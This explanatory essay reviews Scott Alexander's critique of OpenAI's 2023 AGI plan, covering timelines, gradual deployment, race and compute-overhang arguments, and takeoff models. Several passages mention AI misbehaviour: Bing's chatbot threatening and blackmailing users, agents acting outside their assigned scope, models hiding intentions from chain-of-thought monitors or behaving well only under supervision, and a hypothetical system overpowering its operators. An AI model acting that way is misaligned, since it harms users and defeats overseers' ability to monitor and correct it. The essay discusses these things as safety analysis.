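# Scott Alexander's critique of OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and Beyond"

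## What did OpenAI say, and what did Alexander object to?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023. In it, chief executive Sam Altman explained why OpenAI would keep building and releasing stronger AI systems while treating them as a possible threat to humanity's existence. The blogger Scott Alexander replied on 1 March in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). Both thought AI smarter than people could be very dangerous. They disagreed about whether building it quickly now leaves more or less time to make it safe, and Alexander questioned how far anyone should trust a company that promises to be careful later.

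OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Alexander described it as human-level AI, a slightly lower bar. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, and by 2023 it had a profit-making arm and a close partnership with Microsoft. In January 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...* (Bove, 2023) quoted Altman describing the worst case as "lights-out for all of us". Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, has many readers among rationalists, a community devoted to clear reasoning, and effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. People in both groups had worried about AI for years before most of the public had used it.

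OpenAI published the statement after releasing ChatGPT in late November 2022 and helping Microsoft launch a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The Bing chatbot had threatened some of its users. Effective altruists were still taking in the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of their largest donors. OpenAI released GPT-4, its next large model, two weeks after Alexander posted his reply.

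### The statement

Altman wrote that AGI might bring abundance, a faster-growing economy and new scientific knowledge, but also misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption. He thought stopping the technology forever was neither possible nor desirable because its benefits could be so great. He then gave three principles. AGI should help humanity flourish as much as possible. People should share its benefits, access to it and control over it widely and fairly. And the world has to get through "massive risks", which Altman proposed to do by releasing weaker versions first and learning from them, so that nobody has only one chance to solve a problem.

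Most of the short-term plan follows from the last of these principles. OpenAI would release successively stronger systems and learn from each, an approach usually called gradual deployment. This would give people and governments time to see what was happening, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. Altman expected wider use of AI to do more good than harm and wanted to promote it. He also wrote that OpenAI was growing more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI. He noted that some people in the field thought the risks fictitious, but said OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". The company would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefit and harm from releases shifted.

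OpenAI also planned to use AI in alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend and value. AI would help humans check the output of more complex models and, later, help invent better alignment techniques. Altman rejected treating safety and capability as separate lines of work: "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." He added that safety progress had to increase relative to capability progress, but he did not propose a way to measure either. He also hoped for a global conversation about how to govern these systems and how to share their benefits and access to them.

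Then came the restraints, some already in place and others only proposed:

- the assist clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first;
- a cap on the returns that shareholders can earn;
- a governing nonprofit with the power to override profit-making interests;
- independent audits before the release of new systems, with more detail to follow later in 2023;
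- at some point, perhaps, independent review before training begins, and an agreement among the most advanced developers to limit the growth of compute, the computing power that goes into new models;
- public standards for when to stop a training run, release a model or withdraw one;
- insight for major governments into training runs above a certain scale.

In the closing pages, Altman wrote that after the first AGI, AI that can speed up its own development might bring major changes surprisingly quickly. Researchers call the passage from the first AGI to far stronger systems "takeoff", which is slow if it lasts years and fast if it lasts months or less. OpenAI thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and expected that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. In a footnote, Altman reported that many at the company thought the safest combination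 was a slow takeoff and short timelines, a timeline being the time left until AI reaches a given level. His reasons were that coordination seemed easier on short timelines and that less unused computing power would be available to drive a sudden jump.

Altman thanked ten outside readers and colleagues by name for reviewing drafts. They included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI; Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy; Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board. Several of these people had spent years warning about AI. Their help did not imply endorsement, since Soares told Altman in comments on the draft that he disagreed on major points.

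### The ExxonMobil comparison

Alexander opened his reply by imagining that ExxonMobil had issued a superb statement on climate change. The company has talked at length with the leading environmentalists, uses all the right phrases, and makes firm commitments. It promises to do everything the environmentalists ask "in the future, when climate change starts to be a real threat".

An environmentalist would be pleased, but would then ask whether there is a single, easily noticed point at which climate change becomes a threat. If there is, they would ask how the company knows that it still lies ahead, and why it shouldn't be careful now. The company expresses no regret for decades of ordinary oil business and has no plan to stop. It may be lying. Even an honest oil company has a financial reason to keep waiting for final proof of a crisis, which may never come.

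Alexander felt the same way about OpenAI, which in his reading had neither apologised for "normal AI company stuff" nor planned to stop doing it. He uses the comparison to criticise the timing of the promises more than their content. If a company promises exemplary conduct after a certain point but decides for itself when that point has come, the promise doesn't require it to change anything now.

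The comparison to an oil company is not entirely fair. Altman wrote that OpenAI was already becoming more cautious, and the cap on returns and the governing nonprofit already existed. But he named no product the company would delay and no current work it would drop, and he gave no threshold or date in the passage on changing course if the balance shifts. The comparison fits that passage well. Alexander himself qualified it. He found the promise more believable from OpenAI than from an oil company, because an AI developer can have real reasons to move fast at one time and carefully later.

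### Burning timeline

He also saw that the comparison with global warming is weakest in how the harm builds up. Each additional half degree of warming makes things worse, but AI may be harmless up to some level and dangerous beyond it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had hurt nobody, and Alexander expected that GPT-4 probably would not either. On this view, OpenAI could build amusing chatbots now and start worrying later.

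Alexander answered, in the voice of AI "doomers", that harmless chatbots still "burn timeline". If AI becomes dangerous at a certain level of capability, alignment researchers have until it reaches that level to learn how to control it. A company that spends heavily on AI and advances the state of the art leaves them less time, even if none of its products does any damage before then. In Alexander's version of the oil story, environmentalists are on course to have solar power ready by 2045, but ExxonMobil invents a super-oil that will put every major city under water by 2031.

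Alexander took the dates from Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts. He wrote that in 2022 its forecasters had expected superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human in nearly all fields) around 2043, but by the time of his post they expected it in 2031. Counting from 2023, that cut the researchers' time from twenty years to eight. He added that the change seemed "kind of like an over-update", meaning that forecasters had moved further than the news warranted.

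These figures show how the mechanism works, but they are less good as a measure of OpenAI's part in it. Forecasts had begun to fall well before ChatGPT. Alexander had recorded the sharpest drop in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a column on prediction markets. In about a week, the Metaculus date for "weakly general AI" (one system that can pass a set of tests, among them a Turing test and the SAT) fell from the 2040s to 2033. Three new systems had just appeared, and only one of them, the image generator DALL-E 2, came from OpenAI. The others were language models, PaLM from Google and Chinchilla from its subsidiary DeepMind. In 2020 the forecast had also been 2033, so part of the fall was a return to an older opinion. Alexander also wondered whether a despairing essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had frightened the forecasters.

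A forecast can move because AI progress has sped up or because people have learned how far it had already come. Only the first burns timeline in Alexander's sense. ChatGPT probably contributed to both, since it drew money and rivals into the field and showed millions of people what language models could already do. Alexander's argument holds as long as OpenAI made progress somewhat faster than it would otherwise have been, which is plausible because GPT-3 had shown other companies what very large language models could do. But he didn't estimate how many of the twelve years were due to OpenAI, and there is no way to work that out from the Metaculus numbers.

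The numbers were rough in any case. Three weeks after Alexander's post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023) reported Metaculus's latest forecasts, and a reader pointed out that they were inconsistent. Forecasters expected superintelligence 42.6 months after weak AGI, or around the end of 2028, but did not expect full AGI until about 2033.

The worry about an over-update nonetheless looks weaker in hindsight. In mid-2026 or a little later, forecasters on Metaculus expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28.1 months after that, or about the start of 2030, a year earlier than the date Alexander had thought too early. The range around the 28.1 months runs from eight months to almost ten years, and the forecasts are still inconsistent, since a separate one puts general AI at November 2030, after the implied date for superintelligence.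 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, lists other reasons for caution. The definition behind the general AI forecast includes robotic skills but not the ability to carry out long projects or reach new scientific insights, and the people who answer seem unusually interested in AI.

Forecasters who specialise in AI have gone further. Alexander later worked with some of them on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Two of his co-authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, also contributed to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026). It predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all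 tasks before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of AI able to replace the best researchers arriving in 2027 somewhat below half. He worried that some people were overreacting, though he too thought superintelligence that year was a real possibility.

Recent evidence favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly every group except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated it. If the Metaculus date of early 2030 is right, alignment researchers had a little under seven years from Alexander's post, and more than half of that time has passed.

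### First reactions, and the rest of the reply

On LessWrong, the forum where much of the rationalist discussion of AI takes place, the statement won some praise even from readers who disagreed with it. The person who posted it objected to parts but commended Altman for writing it, and singled out the passages on safety standards as clear and useful. Another reader found the stress on what the public wants odd and suspected that the case for short timelines was a rationalisation of what Altman wanted to do anyway. That reader was still glad the document existed because, although the words were easy to say, a company's leadership had now included the risk of extinction in its stated view of the world. A third reader called the text weak and written to avoid controversy, and a fourth thought Altman was treating alignment as an ordinary engineering problem.

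Not every critic agreed that AGI was near. On 10 March, Bashir (2023) argued in *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet* that fundamental limitations kept the models behind ChatGPT and Bing from being anything worth calling AGI.

Alexander's own response was mixed, much like the reception on LessWrong. After explaining why the critics were angry, he tried to make a stronger case for OpenAI than Altman had. He had not asked anyone at the company, so he guessed at its reasoning from debates he had heard: careful developers should keep their lead over careless ones, research now might prevent a sudden jump later, and an early scare might alert governments to the danger. He doubted that any of this would work as planned. He then considered the cynical view that OpenAI was a normal corporation putting out pleasant statements to defuse criticism. He wrote that he hated this conclusion and was trying to resist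 it, since people at OpenAI had been kind to him. But people at FTX had also been kind to him, and FTX also had a likeable founder called Sam and a plan to do good on a large scale.

Alexander still accepted OpenAI's offer in the end. He wrote that critics should thank the company, help it turn its words into real commitments and "do our best to hold them to it", but that they didn't have to like it or stop preparing for a betrayal. He wanted firmer terms for the assist clause in particular, such as who decides that a rival is close to AGI and who decides that it is safety-conscious. In the middle of the post, he left himself a reminder for 1 March 2024 to check whether any of this had made progress.

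## Does releasing AI step by step justify moving fast?

OpenAI answered the charge of burning timeline by arguing that people learn to handle AI through experience with it. It wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made planning in the abstract hard. It preferred to deploy AI gradually, with "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

Alexander objected that this reasoning doesn't support going at full speed. A developer who wanted society to adjust gradually would release one system, then hold back the next until people had adapted and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from the first. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to ChatGPT or the Bing chatbot, and OpenAI was already about to announce GPT-4. In his view, OpenAI was gradual only in that it wasn't doing lots of research in secret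 and then releasing it all at once.

Taken literally, Alexander's schedule would end releases altogether, since researchers never learn everything about a system. But his point holds on the weaker claim that if a company releases models to learn from them, the time between releases should depend on how long the learning takes. Altman gave no such interval in his statement. The case for gradual deployment is a good reason to prefer small steps to large ones, but it doesn't establish how quickly a company should take them.

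### Soares's comments on the draft

Nate Soares doubted that step-by-step release would remove the danger, even at a slow pace. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, he published his notes on Altman's draft alongside the final wording. Altman had written in the draft that deploying weaker versions would avoid a "one shot to get it right" scenario. Soares replied that this does not help with the one-shot problems he expected, and that it looked to him like a rationalisation for continuing enjoyable work on capabilities. He predicted sharp changes regardless of a company's release policy.

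He recorded his disagreement without arguing it in full. The usual argument for this view starts from the fact that engineers can correct a weak system after it fails, because the system can't stop them. The first system strong enough to evade or overpower its operators is in a situation none of its predecessors faced, so their good behaviour is limited evidence about what it will do. If it fails, there may be nobody left in a position to correct it, however many systems were released before it.

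How much this matters depends on how different the dangerous system is from earlier ones. Earlier failures give fair warning if the new system is only slightly stronger and fails in similar ways, but not if it is much stronger or behaves well only when it expects supervision. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described this as the fundamental challenge of alignment. He wrote that as models get smarter, they face situations less and less like their training, and it can be hard for their makers to be sure how they will act. This gives Soares some support from inside the company, though it doesn't show that a single failure would be final.

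Soares also wrote that people could learn from AI systems without releasing more of them, such as by studying how existing models work inside. He thought that if capability research stopped, alignment researchers would have many years' worth of work to catch up on.

Several passages changed between the draft and the published statement:

| Altman's draft | Soares's comment | Published version |
|---|---|---|
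| Weaker releases "avoid" a one-shot scenario | They don't help with the one-shot problems he expects | Weaker releases "minimize" one-shot scenarios |
| Safety and capability progress often have to come together | Capability runs far ahead, and keeping the current ratio would be fatal | Adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase |
| OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefit and harm shifted | Too vague to understand | OpenAI would change its plans "around continuous deployment" |
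| A sentence referring back to OpenAI's approach to alignment research | Basically doesn't work unless the early systems are already very aligned | Sentence deleted |

The added sentence about the ratio is the largest concession. Soares had asked for detail in the passage on plans, but the new wording narrowed the promise to cover releases and not the training of new models. Other people also reviewed the draft, so his comments may not have caused every edit. Soares thought Altman had reworded sentences to leave room for more views, sometimes including his, without engaging enough to change his mind on the important disagreements.

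### Saving the slowdown for later

Gradual release did not explain OpenAI's speed, so Alexander tried to work out what would. The arguments that follow are his guesses, and OpenAI never endorsed them in this form.

The race argument starts from the premise that alignment researchers learn more from time spent with later, more dangerous AI systems. In the 1970s, Alexander wrote, alignment researchers working on industrial robot arms would have learned nothing useful. In 2023 they could study how to stop language models from saying bad words, but not how to stop an AGI from inventing superweapons, because no AGI capable of that existed yet.

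Suppose careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. (Alexander noted that people who argue this way usually count themselves among the careful and have Mark Zuckerberg and China in mind as the careless.) The careful developers can slow down by two years before the others catch up, but only once. Slowing down now would give researchers two extra years with harmless chatbots, while waiting five or ten years, until just before dangerous systems appear, would give them those years with the systems that matter. So the careful developers should keep going at full speed for now.

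This argument assumes that a leader can save its lead for later. In practice, a leader keeps its lead by advancing the state of the art, which shows rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to spend more.

The fire alarm argument is about the political response to a frightening AI incident. When Bing's chatbot tried to blackmail users, nobody was hurt and people laughed it off. Alexander supposed that a stronger AI would eventually do something really frightening, perhaps murder a few people with a drone. Governments might then respond together, more talented people might move into alignment research, and AI labs might find it easier to agree on a truce. These responses would be far more useful five years before misaligned superintelligence than five months before it, and going faster now might leave more time between the incident and superintelligence.

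Speed alone can't lengthen the interval between the scare and the catastrophe, however, because faster progress brings both nearer. The interval grows only if something slows progress between them, such as a leader giving up its lead or, as in Alexander's compute argument, a shortage of computing power. People also have to recognise the scare as a warning. By September 2026, Pachocki could cite an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which AI agents had clearly acted outside their assigned scope. A run of such incidents may alarm specialists without producing the single shock the argument relies on.

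### When the trade pays

Both arguments recommend giving up a lot of time now to get a little more later. Alexander set three conditions for this to be a good deal:

- Losing time now actually buys time later. For the race argument, this means getting a lead and keeping it.
- A little late time is worth a lot of early time.
- Everyone plays their part until the end. Companies turn their lead into safety work instead of lucrative products, and governments respond responsibly to a crisis.

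He was sceptical of all of them. An inequality, which is an illustration and not part of his post, shows how they fit together. Suppose that moving fast gives up *x* early years for *y* late years. Let *v* be the worth of one late year in early years, and *p* the chance that the late time is gained and well used. The trade pays only if

*p* × *v* × *y* > *x*

Suppose a developer gives up four early years to gain the two-year lead in Alexander's example, and each late year is worth four early ones. If the plan is certain to work, the two late years are worth eight early years, twice what the developer gave up. With a 75 per cent chance of success they are worth six, still more than the four it gave up. At 50 per cent the developer breaks even, and at 25 per cent it loses half of what it gave up. The chance of success, *p*, falls quickly when a plan has several steps. If keeping the lead, slowing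 down at the right moment and using the time well each have an independent 70 per cent chance, *p* is about 34 per cent.

The quantity *x* includes only the time that this developer's speed takes away from the whole field. If rivals would have made the same advances a few months later anyway, *x* is small, and OpenAI could fairly argue this in its defence. But rivals that close behind will catch up soon, so a small *x* tends to come with a small *y*.

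### How long leads last

Alexander thought AI companies had a poor record of establishing a lead up to 2023. DeepMind had believed it was establishing one, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then hoped to establish its own lead, but within a few months of its GPT models, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. Within a few months of DALL-E, small startups had released the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. He concluded that this research had "just moved everyone forward together".

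GPT-4, which came out two weeks later, did much better. The research group Epoch AI ranks models on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-4 was at the top for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's o1 had the next longest run, a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the top model has changed 17 times since then. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Companies' leads are somewhat longer, because a company stays ahead when it replaces its own best model.

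A year is a substantial lead, but according to the race argument, the leader should save its lead until just before AI becomes dangerous, and OpenAI's was gone by early 2024. In October of that year, Fortune (2024) reported the investor Nathan Benaich's finding that OpenAI's advantage over other laboratories had largely eroded.

User votes show the same convergence. On the Arena website, people choose the better of two models' answers, and their votes produce ratings like those of chess players. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI's best model had 1,322 points in early 2023 and Google's had 1,117. By March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the standard formula for such ratings, people would have preferred OpenAI's answer to Google's about three times in four in 2023, but Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only 53 per cent of the time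 in 2026. Stanford HAI warns that the ratings may partly reflect how well developers have adapted to the site.

The ranking of the leading AI companies also keeps changing. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) said OpenAI looked unstoppable until autumn 2025, when Google became the frontrunner, followed by Anthropic in the spring. In September the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third, with the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.AI fifth and sixth, ahead of Google. China and Zuckerberg's Meta, the rivals in Alexander's version of the race argument, were thus close behind the leaders.

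Leads over the next tier last longer. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a useful comparison because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. To measure the lag, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model on each day and finds the last date when no model was significantly better. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, some of which are private so that developers cannot easily train on the questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate results for cybersecurity, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

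| Comparison | Average or estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if the open model must score strictly higher | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models on public benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open and closed models on private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
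| Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best models, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers of open models seem to tune their models more heavily to public tests. The true gap may be even longer, since leading companies don't always release their strongest models. The gap has also grown since January 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 brought open models closest to the leaders.

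The leading company therefore seems to be a few months ahead of its nearest competitor at most, and the leading companies together are perhaps four to ten months ahead of everyone else. Both leads are well short of two years. If the lead is four months and a late year is still worth four early ones, even a plan that is certain to work justifies giving up only 16 early months. To justify giving up four years, a late year would have to be worth at least twelve early ones. That is conceivable if AI is doing most of the research by then, but rivals would have AI researchers too. The leading companies could gain more time by slowing down together, if they were willing.

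### What late time is worth

The alignment researchers Alexander had talked to said existing models already gave them as much work as they could handle. They could probably do better work with more advanced models, but they would have preferred to understand the current generation properly before the next arrived. One said the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. These conversations were private, and Alexander didn't say how many researchers he had asked. Still, their comments fit Soares's view that there would be years of useful work to do during a pause.

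OpenAI, however, said that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that speed helped. If a company always gives its researchers the newest model, most of their good work will involve the newest model, whether a new one arrives every year or every five years.

Pachocki made a stronger case in 2026. He wrote that progress on alignment and monitoring had generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress", and gave two examples. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was key to training the early AI assistants. People judge a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. The second is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers look for signs of trouble in the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer. OpenAI rewards the result and tries not to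 supervise the steps, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions when writing them.

Human feedback is the weaker example for OpenAI's case. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated the method in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, which suggests that people can learn useful things from fairly primitive systems. Chain-of-thought monitoring supports the case much better. Nobody could have developed it properly before reasoning models existed, however long they had studied GPT-3, so time spent studying a later generation was more useful than time spent on an earlier one.

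But Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. So the technique became possible with later models, but is becoming less effective as models advance further. This supports the view that time late in AI development is highly valuable, but it also supports the researchers who wanted longer with each generation, because they would have more time to use the method while it still works.

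### What OpenAI forecast before releasing GPT-4

OpenAI had itself studied how much a release might speed up the field. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model in March 2023, describes "acceleration risk", the risk that racing between developers could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and shorten AI timelines. OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before the launch.

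OpenAI also asked people with strong records in forecasting competitions how different release plans would affect this risk. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It noted that its forecasting methods were still experimental and that a quieter launch has limited effect when a model offers new abilities that people can easily try. A separate evaluation concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand for competing products there.

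This is mixed evidence about the company's conduct. OpenAI held back a model for half a year and then published a forecast that counted against its decision. A company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to do that. But OpenAI chose the faster course knowing what the forecasters expected. It didn't publish the size of the predicted effect or explain why the benefits of releasing in March outweighed it, so outsiders could not check its judgement. The half-year was also not a complete pause in releases, because ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot both came out during it. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing's chatbot had been running on GPT-4.

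OpenAI also did not wait for all the safety tests it thought necessary. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had tested early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources, and found them ineffective at it. But ARC did not have access to the final version, which was better at solving problems, and could not train the model further for the task. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do this extra training before anyone could reliably judge these risks in the model OpenAI was releasing that day.

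## Would waiting have made a sudden jump more likely?

OpenAI had another reason not to wait. A delay might make powerful AI arrive more abruptly. Altman made this argument in his footnote, where he called short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of four combinations of timeline and takeoff speed. A slow takeoff gives people time to adapt and to solve safety problems by experiment, but the preference for short timelines is harder to understand. Apart from easier coordination, Altman's only reason for it was that short timelines seemed more likely to bring a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang".

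A compute overhang is computing power that is available but that AI developers are not yet using. Suppose the compute a developer can afford doubles every two years, and all work on AI stops for ten years while chipmakers carry on. Ten years contain five doublings, so when developers resume, they can jump straight to training a model with 32 times as much compute for the same money. If they had kept working, they would have reached that level in five smaller steps, with two years to study each.

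This assumes that chips improve just as fast without AI. Since AI developers are now among the chip industry's most important customers, a ten-year halt would probably slow chip progress too, making the jump smaller.

### Alexander's version

Alexander did not quote Altman's footnote, but his "compute argument" in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* supports the same advice for different reasons. He supposed that people could probably deal with an AI with an IQ of 200, but perhaps not one with an IQ of 1,000, so they should want as much time as possible between the two. Researchers could learn a lot from the weaker AI, which would already be dangerous in the relevant ways. It might also do some of the alignment research, since it would probably still be on people's side most of the time.

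In Alexander's version, if people do little AI research now, they will leave undiscovered algorithms that could get better performance out of the same computers. An AI with an IQ of 200 could find these algorithms and use them to reach an IQ of 1,000 before anyone noticed. If people do the research now, they will find the easy improvements themselves, and further progress will have to wait for bigger computers. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers can't immediately spend $1 billion, and somebody would probably notice if a rogue AI placed such a large order with the chipmaker Nvidia.

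| | Altman's footnote | Alexander's compute argument |
|---|---|---|
| What piles up during a delay | Cheaper and more plentiful chips | Undiscovered ways to use chips better |
| Who suddenly uses it | Developers who resume work | An AI somewhat smarter than people |
| Main assumption | Chips keep improving while AI work stops | Easy improvements run out before AI can find them itself |

Alexander rejected this argument together with the race and fire alarm arguments, but few of his objections apply to it. His evidence that leads don't last doesn't matter here, because companies that advance together still use up the easy improvements, which is what the compute argument supports. Companies' self-restraint matters less too, because a shortage of computers would slow them down even if they didn't want to slow down. One objection that does apply is that alignment researchers told him they already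 had plenty to study, which makes extra time with stronger AI less valuable. He also doubted in general that losing time now would gain time later, but his only example was about leads. He didn't ask whether the easy improvements would run out.

### How much would be left for AI to discover?

Three months later, Alexander described a model that helps to answer this. His June 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten explains a report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy on what happens when AI starts to do AI research. One of Davidson's rough calculations goes as follows:

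- If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years.
- The easy discoveries come first, so suppose that by the time AGI exists a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years.
- Training an AI takes much more compute than running it. A tenth of the computing power that trained the first AGI could run about 100 million copies, each as productive as a human researcher.
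- Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million researchers gives about two weeks. Davidson put the first doubling at about a month.

The compute argument relies on the hundredfold increase in the second step. Without it, the same 100 million AI researchers would need only three and a half hours for the first doubling. By using up the easy improvements, people would have slowed that doubling from hours to weeks, which is still far too fast for human alignment researchers to keep up with.

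But AI researchers also need compute for experiments. Sceptics expect the first few thousand of them to do everything that can be done without a new training run or chip factory, and the rest to sit idle. Davidson handles this with a standard economic formula in which a number called rho measures how far one input can replace another. When rho is negative, the scarcer input holds back the rest. Davidson chose −0.5, based on similar cases in economics. In a simplified version with only two inputs, compute *C* and research labour *L*, research output would be

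*Y* = 1 / (*a*/√*C* + (1 − *a*)/√*L*)²

where *a* is the weight of compute. If *C* and *L* both start at 1 and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour can multiply output by no more than 1/*a*². That is four times if compute and labour count equally, and about eleven times if compute has a weight of 0.3. A bottleneck of this kind limits the acceleration without preventing it, and the limit depends heavily on a weight that nobody knows well.

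Davidson expected it to take about three years to get from AI that could do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He expected superintelligence to follow within 1 to 12 months, mostly through better software. Alexander admitted he had been wrong to call this kind of takeoff slow. Davidson's full model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, and the intelligence explosion disappeared when Alexander switched the online version to its conservative settings.

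If Davidson's central estimate is right, the compute argument fails, because many improvements will still be available when AI takes over the research. If the sceptics are right, limited compute will slow takeoff, but mainly because experiments need compute, and getting that benefit wouldn't require rushing research now.

Later evidence has not settled the matter. In July 2026, a reader on LessWrong estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which would make rapid improvement on existing machines harder. In November, the testing organisation METR reported on how AI is speeding up AI research, and Mowshowitz wrote that many people reconsidered their timelines in response. But companies have been adding chips all along, so progress at their laboratories doesn't show how fast AI could improve itself if the supply of chips stopped growing.

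Alexander did not treat a fast takeoff as a reason to hurry. He ended the June post by calling for clear criteria for when AI companies will stop and reassess safety, arguing that progress will speed up just when it becomes most dangerous.

### A dispute over the word "overhang"

Readers on LessWrong were unsure what Altman's footnote meant. One pointed out that developers could still greatly increase their use of compute. If AGI came within a few years, it would arrive long before they reached the limit, so the overhang seemed largest on *short* timelines. Another replied that Altman must mean hardware piling up during a delay. After ten years without AI work, an AGI might run on a small cluster of computers or even a laptop. The first reader agreed that this made sense but found the wording confusing, because developers might take ten years to reach AGI by working steadily or by stopping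 for ten years and then building it almost at once, and only the halt creates the overhang Altman feared.

Past growth in training compute supports the first reader's point about unused capacity. By early 2024, the compute used to train AI models had grown roughly a hundred-millionfold since 2010, according to Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. If affordable compute had doubled every two years, as in the illustration above, cheaper chips would account for only a 128-fold increase. Most of the growth would have come from developers buying more chips and using them for longer, and in 2023 they could still do much more of both.

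The distinction also makes Altman's argument a weaker reply to Alexander, who had suggested waiting between releases, not stopping all AI work for a decade. Developers who work more slowly still use better chips as they arrive, so much less unused computing power builds up.

### The case for short timelines

In a 2023 LessWrong post, Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz set out a fuller case for OpenAI's view. Neither worked at OpenAI or was in touch with its leaders, and neither was fully convinced. They agreed that the best outcome would be a long timeline followed by a slow takeoff, which gives people more time before the takeoff than a short timeline does and as much time during it. Short timelines were attractive only because they might make a slow takeoff more likely.

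Their first reason was that coordination would be easier in 2023, when a handful of Western companies led the field and most of them recognised the risks. Later there might be more companies, including less careful ones and some in China. Their other reason was that the compute overhang was plausibly smaller than it would be in future, when a new chip technology or a rush of investment might suddenly increase the supply of compute. A ban on large training runs would add to the overhang directly. It could therefore be safer for the leading company to use all the available compute, even if this brought AGI closer.

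The case also depends on two other assumptions. The first is that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and governments often regulate only after a problem appears. The second is that people can survive such a takeoff, for example because companies stop when tests reveal dangerous abilities, or because each generation of AI can help align the next. Hadshar and Lintz said they understood the argument for survival least.

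The argument from coordination looks weak now that Chinese developers are close behind the leading companies. Moving fast may even have contributed to this. When OpenAI published its statement, one LessWrong reader objected that ChatGPT's release had shortened timelines and made coordination harder.

A reader of Hadshar and Lintz's post objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies have more control over when takeoff starts. A company could therefore give up the extra years before takeoff and still get a fast one, even if short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely.

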